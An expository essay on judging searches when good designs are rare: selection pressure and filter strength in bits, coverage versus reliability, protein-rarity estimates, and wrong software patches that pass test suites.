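# How far to trust a search when good designs are rare: selection pressure, filters and the number of alternatives

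## Searches, filters and rare designs

In the broad sense used in engineering, biology and computer science, a search is any process that proposes candidates and keeps some of them. An aircraft company searches when its engineers sketch wings and discard most of the sketches. Natural selection searches through mutations, and training a neural network searches through settings of the network's internal numbers. These searches usually look for something rare. For example, almost any other arrangement of an airliner's parts would crash or never leave the ground, yet thousands of airliners fly every day.

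Nearly every random arrangement of an airliner's parts would crash, but this doesn't mean a given airliner probably will, because nobody builds airliners by arranging parts at random. Suppose two workshops have the same crate of parts. One ships whatever comes together first, while the other flies each prototype for a thousand hours and scraps the ones that malfunction. Arrangements that fly are equally rare for both workshops, but the first one's planes would be too dangerous to board. Any forecast about the finished product therefore also has to account for what the workshop proposes and what it throws out.

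Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, made a similar point about a Toyota Corolla in *Optimization* (2008). A Corolla contains about 10^29 atoms. Someone who tried a random arrangement of them every Planck interval, an extremely short unit of time, would wait many ages of the universe to get even a wagon. Yudkowsky's audiences often objected that this sounds like the creationist argument about shaking a box of atoms and waiting for a rabbit to fall out. The creationist argument gets the arithmetic right but leaves out natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and loses others over a few billion years. Rarity still matters because it determines how far proposing and rejecting designs must together narrow the possibilities.

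### A sorting program and ten tests

Suppose someone needs a program that puts any list of numbers into ascending order, asks a language model to write one, and checks the result on ten lists. The *design space* is the set of all candidates the search could in principle return, which here is every program the model might write. The *specification* is what the design has to do, which here is to sort every list, including the empty list and lists with repeated numbers. A *good design* is a candidate that meets the specification. A program can sort all ten test lists correctly and still fail on others, and most of the difficulty in judging a search comes from that gap.

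The language model is the *generator*, the source of candidates. In other searches chance, mutation or an engineer fills that place. Write p for the *share of good designs*, the probability that a candidate from this generator is good. The number belongs to the generator as much as to the task. A random string of characters is almost never a sorting program, while a strong model gets this one right nearly every time. (Where there is no generator to point to, only a bare space of possibilities, the answer depends on how one counts them.)

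The ten lists are a *filter*, a test or selection step that lets some candidates through and rejects others. The *true-pass rate*, s, is the probability that a good design passes, and the *false-pass rate*, f, is the probability that a bad one does. A correct program sorts all ten lists, so s is 1 here, though a strict time limit or a mistake in the answer key would lower it. A *false pass* is a design that passes the filter but does not meet the specification. For example, a program that silently drops repeated numbers passes if none of the ten lists contains a repeat.

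As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 100 generated programs is good (p) and that 1 in 100 bad programs passes the test (f). Out of 10,000 programs, about 100 are good, and all of them pass. About 99 of the 9,900 bad ones also pass. The tester is left with about 199 programs that look equally correct, but only about half of them are correct.

### Counting in bits

Rarities in this subject range from one in a hundred to one in a number with thousands of zeros, so people usually give them as logarithms. Each bit halves the probability, so a one-in-eight event is 3 bits, one in a thousand is about 10, and one in a million is about 20. Multiplying probabilities adds their bits, so a step that keeps one candidate in a thousand, followed by another that keeps one in a thousand of those, comes to about 20 bits.

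*Selection pressure* and *filter strength*, both measured in bits here, are easy to confuse. Selection pressure, also called optimisation pressure, measures how small a fraction of the candidates the search keeps. If the fraction is α, the pressure is log2(1/α) bits, the scale on which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) plots the effect of selecting harder. Filter strength is the ratio s/f. The ten lists keep 199 programs in 10,000, a pressure of 5.7 bits, and their strength is 100, or 6.6 bits. High pressure alone is not evidence that the remaining programs are good. If a lottery that discards 98 per cent of the programs unread replaced the ten lists, the pressure would hardly change, but the strength would drop to zero bits, because the lottery keeps good and bad programs at the same rate.

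Yudkowsky used bits for a third purpose, to measure what a search has achieved. The recipe in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs an ordering of the outcomes from worse to better and some way of measuring the size of the space. Take the outcome that the search reached. Find the fraction of the space that ranks at least as high. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

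optimisation power = −log2(fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

The second best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of 2/8, or 2 bits. A result that only one random try in a million would equal gives 19.9 bits. The sorting program has two possible ranks, good and bad. If the generator's own output is the baseline, a good program scores log2(1/p), or 6.6 bits, and a bad program scores 0 bits, no matter how many tests it passes.

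Biologists arrived at the same formula separately. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) builds on the "functional information" of the biochemist Jack Szostak and coworkers, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of configurations that perform some function to at least a stated degree. An RNA molecule of n letters has 4^n possible sequences, so if exactly one of them performs best, that sequence carries 2n bits. The worst-performing sequence carries none, since every sequence does at least as well. Wong and colleagues concede that nobody can compute the figure for most systems of interest, because doing so requires knowing how well all the other configurations would work, including those that no one has made.

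Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, criticised Yudkowsky's measure in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) because it tracks how hard a result is to hit but not how good the result is. A machine might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear such a machine. One commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, a single bit guarantees 0.99 and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply seems right, but it also implies that bits and value are separate quantities.

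"Hard to hit" means only that a blind guess is unlikely to succeed. Another commenter compared finding the missing number in a sum with finding the true-or-false settings that satisfy a large logical formula. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, but schoolchildren can solve the first, and no one knows a fast general method for the second. A third complaint was that exhaustive search gets the highest score if it has unlimited time. Yudkowsky had already partly answered this by proposing to divide optimisation power by the resources used.

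Later proposals try to bring value back into the measure, with mixed success. Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) first replaces the raw count of outcomes with a default distribution, the probabilities that would hold if the searcher did nothing, so that 2 bits means a one-in-four chance of doing this well by default. It then tries weighting each outcome by how far its value exceeds that of the worst outcome, which makes the answer depend on an outcome that may never occur. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability puts every real outcome almost equally far above the worst, so the weights even out and the formula approaches Yudkowsky's. MacDermott says that this can push the score arbitrarily low, but that does not follow from the formula. The essay also examines a scheme by John Wentworth that turns values into code lengths. In that scheme, doubling every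 value doubles the bits, even though the scale of the values is arbitrary. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) renews the objection that a ranking without values contains too little information for a good measure.

Qin and Zhang (2026) offer a more practical revision in *Agentic System as Compressor*. They score a whole system of model, tools and checker by the length of the message it needs to reproduce an acceptable output. A component's value is the average number of bits saved by adding it. This measure can detect improvements too small to show up in success counts. If a new tool raises the chance of success from one in a trillion to one in a billion, a thousand trials will show no successes before or after, but the tool has saved 10 bits. Qin and Zhang found savings in all five of their test settings, including chess moves and protein sequences, though they kept the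 experiments deliberately small.

Armstrong's objection matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a design meets its specification, because a specification sorts designs into good and bad, so there are no finer differences in value to lose. The objection becomes serious as soon as a search ranks its candidates by a score.

### Coverage and reliability

Saying that a search "works" can mean two things: that it tries a good design, or that it returns one. Its *coverage* is the probability that at least one of the candidates it tries is good. For N independent candidates, each good with probability p, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)^N. It depends on the generator and the number of candidates, but not on the filter. The search's *reliability* is the probability that the design it returns is good.

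The sorting example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the tester draws programs one at a time, stops at the first that passes the ten lists, and gives up after N attempts.

| Most programs tried (N) | Coverage | Chance that some program passes | Chance of ending with a good program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.6% | 43.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 50.2% |

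A run of 500 attempts will almost certainly include a good program, but the tester still ends up with a bad one about half the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to divide computing effort between generating answers and checking them, gives the general formula behind the last column. The chance of success is the chance that at least one candidate passes multiplied by the share of passing candidates that are good. More attempts push the first factor towards 1 but don't change the second, which is 50.3 per cent here, so raising the chance of success above that takes a better generator or a better filter.

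The reverse can also happen, when a search has a perfect filter but too few attempts. If the tester accepts only programs with a machine-checked proof that they sort every list, and can try only ten, any program the tester accepts will be correct, but nine times in ten the search will find none.

Language model researchers have had to make this distinction because it is easy to sample many answers. Their standard measure of coverage is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as pass@k minus the rate at which the system selects a correct answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends that evaluators separately report coverage, the accuracy of the selection when a correct candidate is present, and the accuracy of the returned answer. A pass@k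 reported without a selector measures only coverage, but readers can easily mistake it for the rate at which the system returns a correct answer.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) also found this gap in experiments. Larger pools of sampled solutions contained the right number more often, but the accuracy of the chosen answer levelled off. The paper tested many remedies, including ensembles of checkers and adaptive sampling, and none closed the gap consistently. A blinded audit then found that only a small fraction of the selected solutions with the right number had a defensible derivation. So even coverage depends on the specification. The pools covered the task "give the right number" well, but for the task "give a sound proof", a right number was often a false pass.

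*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that drawing more samples makes a useful candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. Recognising one requires information about quality from another source, such as a checker.

### When the search stops

Reliability also depends on the rule by which a search ends, and the same ten lists can serve under quite different rules.

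The table is for a tester who takes the first candidate that passes. If p, s and f are known and the draws are independent, the number of failures before that pass affects how long the search takes but not how likely the candidate is to be good. A program that passes on the third attempt is as likely to be good as one that passes on the three-hundredth, because each is a random draw from the programs that pass.

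Another tester might start from a fixed list and keep whatever passes, as a laboratory does when it screens a library of compounds. The result is a set, possibly an empty one, that may include false passes. A longer list tends to produce more of them. Adding 10,000 bad programs to the list would produce about 100 more false passes and no more good programs, so under this rule each survivor is less likely to be good when there are more bad alternatives.

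The remaining rule is to take the candidate with the top *score*, a measured number that ranks the candidates and may differ from their true value. Picking the best of N candidates keeps a fraction 1/N, so picking the best of 1,000 applies about 10 bits of selection pressure. This rule always returns a candidate, so if the best program in a batch sorts only nine lists out of ten, the search returns it even though it has already failed a test. The rule also has no fixed false-pass rate, because whether a bad candidate is selected depends on how the others score. A larger batch brings more good candidates but also more chances for a bad one to score unusually well. In the geometry experiments, when correct solutions were scarce in the pool, the checker often ranked a wrong one first.

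On the sorting task, choosing the program with the top score can amount to choosing the first one that passes. When several programs score ten out of ten, the maximum, the score cannot distinguish between them, and a tester who picks one at random is back to even odds.

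## Estimating how rare good designs are

In the sorting example, we assumed that p, the share of good designs, was one program in a hundred. In practice someone has to estimate p, and the method depends on how large the design space is and how rare good designs are.

### Counting and sampling

In a small space, one can check every candidate. For example, a program can try to sort three numbers using only steps that compare the numbers in two given places and swap them if the larger one comes first. Three places allow three such steps, so there are 27 programs of three steps. Running all 27 on the six possible orders of three numbers shows that exactly 6 always sort them, so p is 6/27, or 22 per cent, with no sampling error. The method soon becomes useless as the space grows. Ten numbers allow 45 such steps, which gives more than 10^49 programs of thirty steps.

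For larger spaces the obvious method is to draw n candidates at random, test them, and divide the number of good ones by n. This works if the sample contains a fair number of successes. If it contains none, the estimate is zero, which is rarely believable, but the sample still puts a ceiling on p. When the draws are independent, the chance that all n candidates are bad is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent ceiling is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

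(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. If p were above this limit, a sample of this size would contain at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the formula when reading about operations with no complications. They gave it for n above 30. If 300 programs all fail, the formula gives an upper limit of 1 per cent for p. For ten failures it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

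The true value of p may be far below the upper bound, since 300 failures would be unsurprising whether p were one in a thousand or one in 10^77. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. For example, a team that took p to be 1 per cent after 300 failures would use the coverage formula to calculate a 95 per cent chance of success in the next 300 attempts. The paper recommends starting from a prior, a distribution that expresses what one already knew about p, and updating it on the sample. It also warns that supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After 300 failures, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives an average of 0.33 per cent for p, and another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that.

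To push the ceiling down to one in 10^11 takes 300 billion failures. Few engineers could run that many tests, but molecular biologists can.

### Sampling random proteins

Proteins are chains built from twenty standard kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 80 has about 10^104 possible sequences. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 × 10^12 such chains at random and looked for any that bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encodes it. This let them pass the whole library over a column carrying ATP, keep the proteins that stuck, copy their RNA, make new protein from the copies and repeat. A binder that starts as one molecule in billions becomes more common with each round.

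*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2 per cent of the library bound the column after eight rounds of selection. That figure describes the enriched library, so it is not an estimate of p. The selection yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Four in 6 × 10^12 is roughly one in 10^12, but the true share may be higher because a selection with this many rounds can lose good binders. Keefe and Szostak put it at about one in 10^11, or 36.5 bits.

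Brem questioned even this figure. The proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used the attached RNA to help hold ATP, so a random library of 10^11 bare proteins might not contain a single binder. The column tested whether proteins could bind ATP with an RNA tail attached, which is a slightly different specification from binding ATP on their own.

For some RNA molecules, researchers can use the known structure to calculate the share of sequences that work. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* does this for ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. It counts the letters that must be fixed and the pairs that must match, then allows for the ways to insert extra letters without harm, which can number in the thousands. It estimates that several kinds of ribozyme each make up about one in 10^12 or 10^13 sequences, a far larger share than if only one sequence worked.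 The method requires knowing which parts of the molecule matter, and it counts only molecules with that structure.

### Extrapolating from a working enzyme

No one could detect a share of good designs as low as one in 10^77 by sampling. Researchers get estimates that low by extrapolating from a design that works, changing it at random and measuring how often it still works.

In 2004, Douglas Axe estimated how rare working sequences are for part of TEM-1 beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critique on the blog The Panda's Thumb, describes the experiment. Axe expected the normal enzyme to tolerate so many changes that its constraints would be hard to measure, and so started with a weakened, temperature-sensitive version. Axe then randomised four clusters of ten amino acids, keeping the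 pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions, and counted the bacteria that could still grow on a low dose of ampicillin. In two clusters about 3 variants in 10,000 worked, and in another 1 in 100,000 did. The remaining cluster produced no working variants, which put its share below 2 in 100,000.

The tenth root of each share gives a rate per position, and the average rate is about 0.38. If that rate holds at all 153 positions, the working share of sequences that already have the right pattern is 0.38^153, or about one in 10^64. Axe then allowed for how rare suitable patterns are and for other folded shapes that might do the same job, and estimated that sequences performing a given function might be as rare as one in 10^77.

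Raising a rate to the power of 153 magnifies any error in it. Extrapolating from either of the two tolerant clusters alone gives about one in 10^54, while the strictest measured cluster gives less than one in 10^76. One cluster had no successes, and Axe included the upper limit on its success rate in the average as if it were a measured rate.

The critique's main objection is that the estimate starts from a weakened enzyme, which has no stability to spare. Changes that would hardly affect the normal enzyme destroy the weakened one, so the estimate comes out too low. The critique also points out that quite different structures do the same job. The metallo-beta-lactamases, for example, break down the same family of antibiotics as TEM-1 but are unrelated to it.

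Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, argues that such experiments err in the opposite direction. They make working sequences look too common because they sample sequences close to a working protein, which tolerate more changes than sequences further away. Miller estimates the rarity of working sequences for the full TEM-1 enzyme, which has 263 amino acids, from published data on accumulating mutations. Once the enzyme has used up its spare stability, only about one further change in three leaves it working. Miller assumes that all working sequences differ from the natural one in at most 150 places, a region that holds about 10^-74 of all sequences. The share of sequences in that region that work is at most (1/3)^150, or about 10^-72. Multiplying the two fractions gives one in 10^146. If one change in two is harmless, the result is one in 10^119.

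The figures Miller calls upper bounds apply only to relatives of TEM-1. The method sets the share of working sequences outside the region to zero, although unrelated enzymes with the same function would be there. The survival curve is also fitted to sequences with at most 14 changes, far fewer than 150. A simpler method in the same paper gives one in 10^124 or one in 10^87 for this enzyme, depending on which of two common cutoffs is used to classify a mutation as harmful.

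Advocates of intelligent design have used Axe's figure to argue that evolution could not have produced such proteins. Miller works at the Biologic Institute, where Axe also worked. The chance of natural selection producing such proteins also depends on whether paths of working sequences connect one protein to another, so even a correct figure would not settle the argument.

### Why the estimates differ

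Keefe and Szostak's figure and Axe's differ by a factor of 10^66, but the two experiments tested proteins for different functions. Binding ATP is much easier than destroying an antibiotic fast enough to keep a bacterium alive.

Changing the task can make good designs much rarer, even when the candidates stay the same. In *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025) put two libraries, each of about 100 million random genes, into *E. coli* bacteria and exposed them to T4, a virus that kills them. One library used a nearly natural mix of amino acids and gave 358 protective genes. The other used only nine kinds, most of them water-repelling, and gave 4,516. The first four genes that the team examined in detail triggered the bacterium's own stress response, which coats the cell in a protective capsule. When the team repeated the screen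 in bacteria that could not make the capsule, the two libraries together gave four protective genes, about a thousandth as many as before.

| What counts as good | Method | Estimated share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects *E. coli* from T4 | Random genes, nine amino acids | 1 in 22,000 | 14 |
| Protects *E. coli* from T4 | Random genes, near-natural mix | 1 in 280,000 | 18 |
| Binds ATP | Random chains of 80 | 1 in 10^11 | 37 |
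| Works as chorismate mutase, an enzyme | Variants of a chain of 93 | 1 in 10^24 | 80 |
| Works as lambda repressor, a gene switch | Variants of a chain of 92 | 1 in 10^63 | 209 |
| Works as a beta-lactamase, in any fold | Variants of a chain of 153 | 1 in 10^77 | 256 |
| Works as a relative of TEM-1 | Mutation data for a chain of 263 | 1 in 10^119 to 10^146 | 395 to 485 |

Length accounts for part of the spread. At Axe's rate of 0.38 per position, the share would be one in 10^34 for a chain of 80 positions and one in 10^64 for a chain of 153. But the shares the 2007 critique gives for chorismate mutase and lambda repressor differ by a factor of 10^39, even though the two proteins are almost the same length.

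The starting point matters too, because extrapolation counts relatives of a known design, while random sampling counts anything that passes the test. Schnettler, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase*, screened about 1.7 million variants of a small artificial protein that had shown no activity in their assay. They found an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule. Twelve of the 14 most active variants carried errors that had cut the chain short, so an estimate based on the full-length variants they had planned would have missed them. (The enzyme is also slow. Each molecule completes about one reaction every half a day, which would fail many specifications.)

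The sampling estimates are more trustworthy because they are based on successes the researchers found, but they cover only fairly easy functions. Miller says no random library has yet produced a protein as precise as a true enzyme. The estimates for demanding functions are all extrapolations, and reasonable changes to their assumptions can shift the answer by dozens of powers of ten.

### Random according to which generator?

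Both of Frumkin's libraries were random, yet one contained more than twelve times as many protective genes as the other. "Random" doesn't determine a probability until someone specifies how to make the draw. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this in 1889 with a problem about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle of radius 1, then add a random chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? Each side lies 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer if its midpoint is closer to the centre than that. The answer depends on how one draws the chord:

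- Choose both endpoints at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer if the other endpoint lands on the arc between the two far corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Half of the points on the radius are close enough to the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
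- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The points that are close enough form a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 for 1/2, because the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position and so the answer should not depend on them. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same principle can give any of the three answers, depending on the physical procedure for drawing the chord. Drory's reply seems right, and it resolves the paradox because each procedure gives only one answer.

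In the same way, p for the 27 small sorting programs depends on the generator, even though the task and the good programs stay the same. If every program is equally likely, p is 22 per cent, because 6 of the 27 sort. A generator that never uses the same step twice in a row can produce only 12 programs, including all 6 that sort, so p is 50 per cent. A generator that never repeats a step can produce only 6 programs, of which 4 sort, so p is 67 per cent.

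"A random protein" is just as ambiguous. Drawing each amino acid with equal probability always gives a chain of the intended length. Drawing DNA letters with equal probability often produces a signal that ends the chain early, and only about 2 per cent of such sequences would encode a full chain of 80 amino acids. Arguments that count the possible goals of an AI system are ambiguous in the same way. The relevant p for judging a search is the one under the generator that the search uses.

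### Hit rates with learned generators

Protein designers have changed how they generate designs within a few years. They often design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind in the laboratory. Older methods mostly used the Rosetta software package, which fits small protein shapes against the target and chooses amino acids with approximate energy formulas. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts their hit rates generally below 1 per cent or below 0.01 per cent, depending on the target.

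Models trained on known proteins do much better. In 2025 the model Chai-2 reached a hit rate of 16 per cent for antibodies across 52 targets, which *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* describes as more than a hundredfold improvement on earlier computational methods. *SeedProteo* (2025) reports 70 to 80 per cent on two targets. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports 29 hits, a rate of 82.9 per cent, for small proteins designed to bind PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment. Its rate for antibody fragments against another target was 44.4 per cent, but that is four hits among the nine designs that cells produced. Counting any designs that cells failed to produce would lower the rate.

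Some teams report coverage, the share of targets for which at least one design worked. *BoltzGen* tested 15 designs for each of nine new targets and found strong binders for six. If every target were equally difficult, a hit rate of only 7 per cent per design would be enough to produce that result. Fifteen misses only put the rate below 18 per cent, so the three failures don't show that good designs were especially rare for those targets. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports binders for 9 of 18 targets, with 4 to 24 designs of each type tested per target.

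The highest hit rates come from a handful of targets, and broader tests give much lower ones. *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions* (Didi, Reidenbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a screen of more than a million designs against 127 targets. In its comparison of methods, 2.45 per cent of the designs from the paper's own model, Proteina-Complexa, bound the intended target and no other. The rate was 1.81 per cent for the best version of BoltzGen, 1.25 for BindCraft and 0.32 for RFdiffusion. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* cites a rate of 10 to 100 per cent reported by BindCraft's developers, depending on the target. Different laboratory tests and stricter definitions of a hit may explain part of the gap. The comparison left out every target for which no method had a hit, and including them would lower all these rates.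 Proteina-Complexa's rate was 63.5 per cent on one target outside the comparison, a receptor called PDGFR, so a single hit rate does not show how well a model will do on other targets.

These rates also depend on the software filters that usually discard most designs before anyone makes them. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* tested the effect of the filter separately from that of the generator. Its team generated about 2 million designs per target with the older Rosetta method, then sent the laboratory about 15,000 chosen with the older physical filters and about 5,000 chosen with AlphaFold2, a model that predicts protein structures. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* attributes much of the earlier success in binder design to such filters, and its own low success rates partly to a weak one. A laboratory hit rate is therefore the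 p of the model and its software filter combined. This is the right figure for someone deciding how many designs to make, but it can't be compared directly with the share of good designs among a model's unfiltered outputs.

A generator can also change during a single project. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target, and used each round of laboratory results to design the next. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, none of the 167 designs in the first round worked, because part of each strand stuck to the sequences the laboratory used to copy it. The 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on p for that round. But 26 per cent of the designs worked in the second round and 42 per cent in the third. The limit was valid for the generator that produced the 167 failures,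 but the agents were proposing different designs by the second round.

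## How much a passed test proves

Before testing, a share p of a generator's candidates are good designs. Passing a test makes a design more likely to be good, by an amount that depends on p and on the two pass rates, s and f.

### The odds rule

A candidate is good with probability p, and a good design passes with probability s, so the chance that a candidate is good and passes is ps. In the same way, the chance that it is bad and passes is (1 − p)f. Dividing ps by (1 − p)f gives the odds that a design is good once it has passed:

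odds that a passed design is good = p/(1 − p) × s/f

Odds of 4 to 1 mean four good designs for every bad one, or a probability of 80 per cent. The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds before the test, and s/f is the filter strength. The rule is Bayes' theorem in odds form. For the sorting programs it gives 1/99 × 100, or about 1 to 1, the same even split as before.

Now suppose that only one candidate in a million is good and that every good design passes.

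| False-pass rate (f) | Odds that a passed design is good | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If a billion candidates include only 1,000 good designs, a test that rejects 999 of every 1,000 bad ones will still pass about a million bad designs along with the good ones.

Because the two factors multiply, a better generator can make up for a weaker test. If one candidate in a thousand were good, a false-pass rate of 1 in 100,000 would be enough to make a candidate that passes 99 per cent likely to be good.

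The rule uses only the ratio of s to f, so a test can reject most good designs and still be strong. A test that passes one good design in ten and one bad design in a billion also gives 99 per cent in the example above, though the search needs about ten times as many candidates to find a good one that passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that used generated tests to select bug fixes. Of the fixes it accepted, 47.8 per cent were correct according to the benchmark's own tests, but it rejected four-fifths of the correct ones.

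### The rule in bits

In bits, the rule becomes a sum:

log2(odds after the test) = log2(odds before the test) + filter strength in bits

Even odds are 0 bits, odds of 99 to 1 are 6.6 bits, and odds of one to a million are −19.9 bits. If only one design in a million is good, a filter must therefore supply about 20 bits to offset that rarity and another 6.6 to make us 99 per cent sure that a design that passes is good.

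Overcoming the rarity of good designs usually takes more bits than raising confidence in the survivors, and can take far more. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent confidence takes only 3.3 more bits, however rare good designs are. But if one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, a screen needs about 43 bits to make 99 per cent of its survivors true binders, so the ratio s/f must be about 10^13. That helps explain why the experimenters sent their library over the column repeatedly.

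Testing alone can't easily show that a filter is this strong. The 3/n formula applies to f as well as to p, so to put f below 1 in 100 million, someone would have to run the test on 300 million known bad designs and see none pass. Claims about very strong filters therefore tend to rest on an argument about how the test works, as with a machine-checked proof, or on several tests combined.

The false-pass rate also depends on the generator, because it is an average over the bad candidates that the generator proposes. A random string of characters will almost never sort ten lists, but a language model's bad programs are often nearly right and so much more likely to pass. Switching to a better generator can therefore raise both p and f, in which case the same test rejects a smaller share of the bad candidates.

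### Wrong repairs that pass every test

In most searches, nobody can count the good and bad designs that pass. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, came close for automatic software repair. A repair system takes a faulty program and its test suite and tries many small edits, called patches, to find one that passes every test. At least one test exposes the fault, and the others check that the rest of the program still works.

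Long and Rinard studied two such systems, SPR and Prophet. Both rank the program's statements by how likely they are to be at fault, giving priority to those that run during failing tests but seldom during passing ones. They then edit the top-ranked statements in a few set ways, such as tightening the condition of an "if" statement, making a line run only in certain cases, or swapping one variable for another. The design space is every edit of these kinds.

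Long and Rinard varied the size of the search space by letting the systems edit the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements, with or without richer sets of conditions and replacements, each switched on separately. This gave 16 search spaces for each of 69 real defects in eight open-source programs, or 1,104 spaces in all. For 45 of the defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. No defect had more than four correct patches in any space, and most had at most one. Judging correctness was fairly easy because the correct patches were all small and matched the developers' fixes.

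For the other 24 defects, Long and Rinard then ran both systems for up to 12 hours on each search space and collected every patch that passed all the tests. Among these, wrong patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For php, an interpreter for a web programming language, they were only tens of times as common. With Prophet's standard settings, 18 of the 285 passing patches for php were correct (one in 16), compared with 7 of 2,564 for the other programs (one in 366).

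Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the tests. The php suite had 8,471 tests, the next largest had 773, and the smallest had 12. In terms of the odds rule, the odds that a passing patch was correct were about 25 times higher for php, a gap of 4.6 bits. The php search spaces were also somewhat smaller, which might account for one of those bits.

Allowing more kinds of edit in more places might seem a good way to repair more defects. For Prophet it did the opposite:

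| Prophet's search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passes first | Wrong patch passes first | No patch passes in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (200 statements) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest (2,000 statements, both extensions) | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet found a correct patch first for nine fewer.

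Part of the reason is that the largest spaces held about 12 times as many candidate edits, and testing them took so long that for seven defects the 12 hours ran out before any patch passed. Wrong patches that pass are especially slow to check because they have to go through the whole suite, whereas one failed test is enough to reject a patch.

Wrong patches also blocked correct ones. A system that returns the first passing patch misses a correct one if a wrong one passes first. With everything else at the standard settings, allowing richer conditions raised the number of passing patches outside php from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones found fell from 7 to 6. Nearly all the additional candidates were bad, so p fell, and the tests were no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

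Both systems did much better than these numbers suggest because they did not try the edits in random order. SPR follows hand-written preferences, such as trying changes to a condition before other edits. Prophet ranks patches with a model trained on fixes by human developers. Long and Rinard calculated how many defects would get a correct patch if a developer read the first ten passing patches for each. Outside php, the developer would find a correct patch for five defects in Prophet's order, but for only about two if the same passing patches came in random order. For php, the order hardly mattered. The developer would find a correct patch for 11 defects in Prophet's order and for an average of 10.4 in random order.

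A learned ranking adds evidence about a patch beyond what the tests provide. It raises the share of good patches near the front of the queue, much as a better generator would, and this matters most when many wrong patches pass the tests.

GenProg, an earlier repair system, had little besides the tests to guide it. Its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found correct patches for only two. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever its output. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the full tests, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program. When Qi and colleagues added tests that caught the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no patches. The stronger tests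 made a wrong patch less likely to pass, but they could not supply a correct patch that GenProg had never proposed.

### Audits of AI-written patches

Language models now write most automatic repairs, and a much larger share of their patches are correct. The standard test has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's own tests. By the end of 2025 the top agent was solving 78.8 per cent of the problems by this measure.

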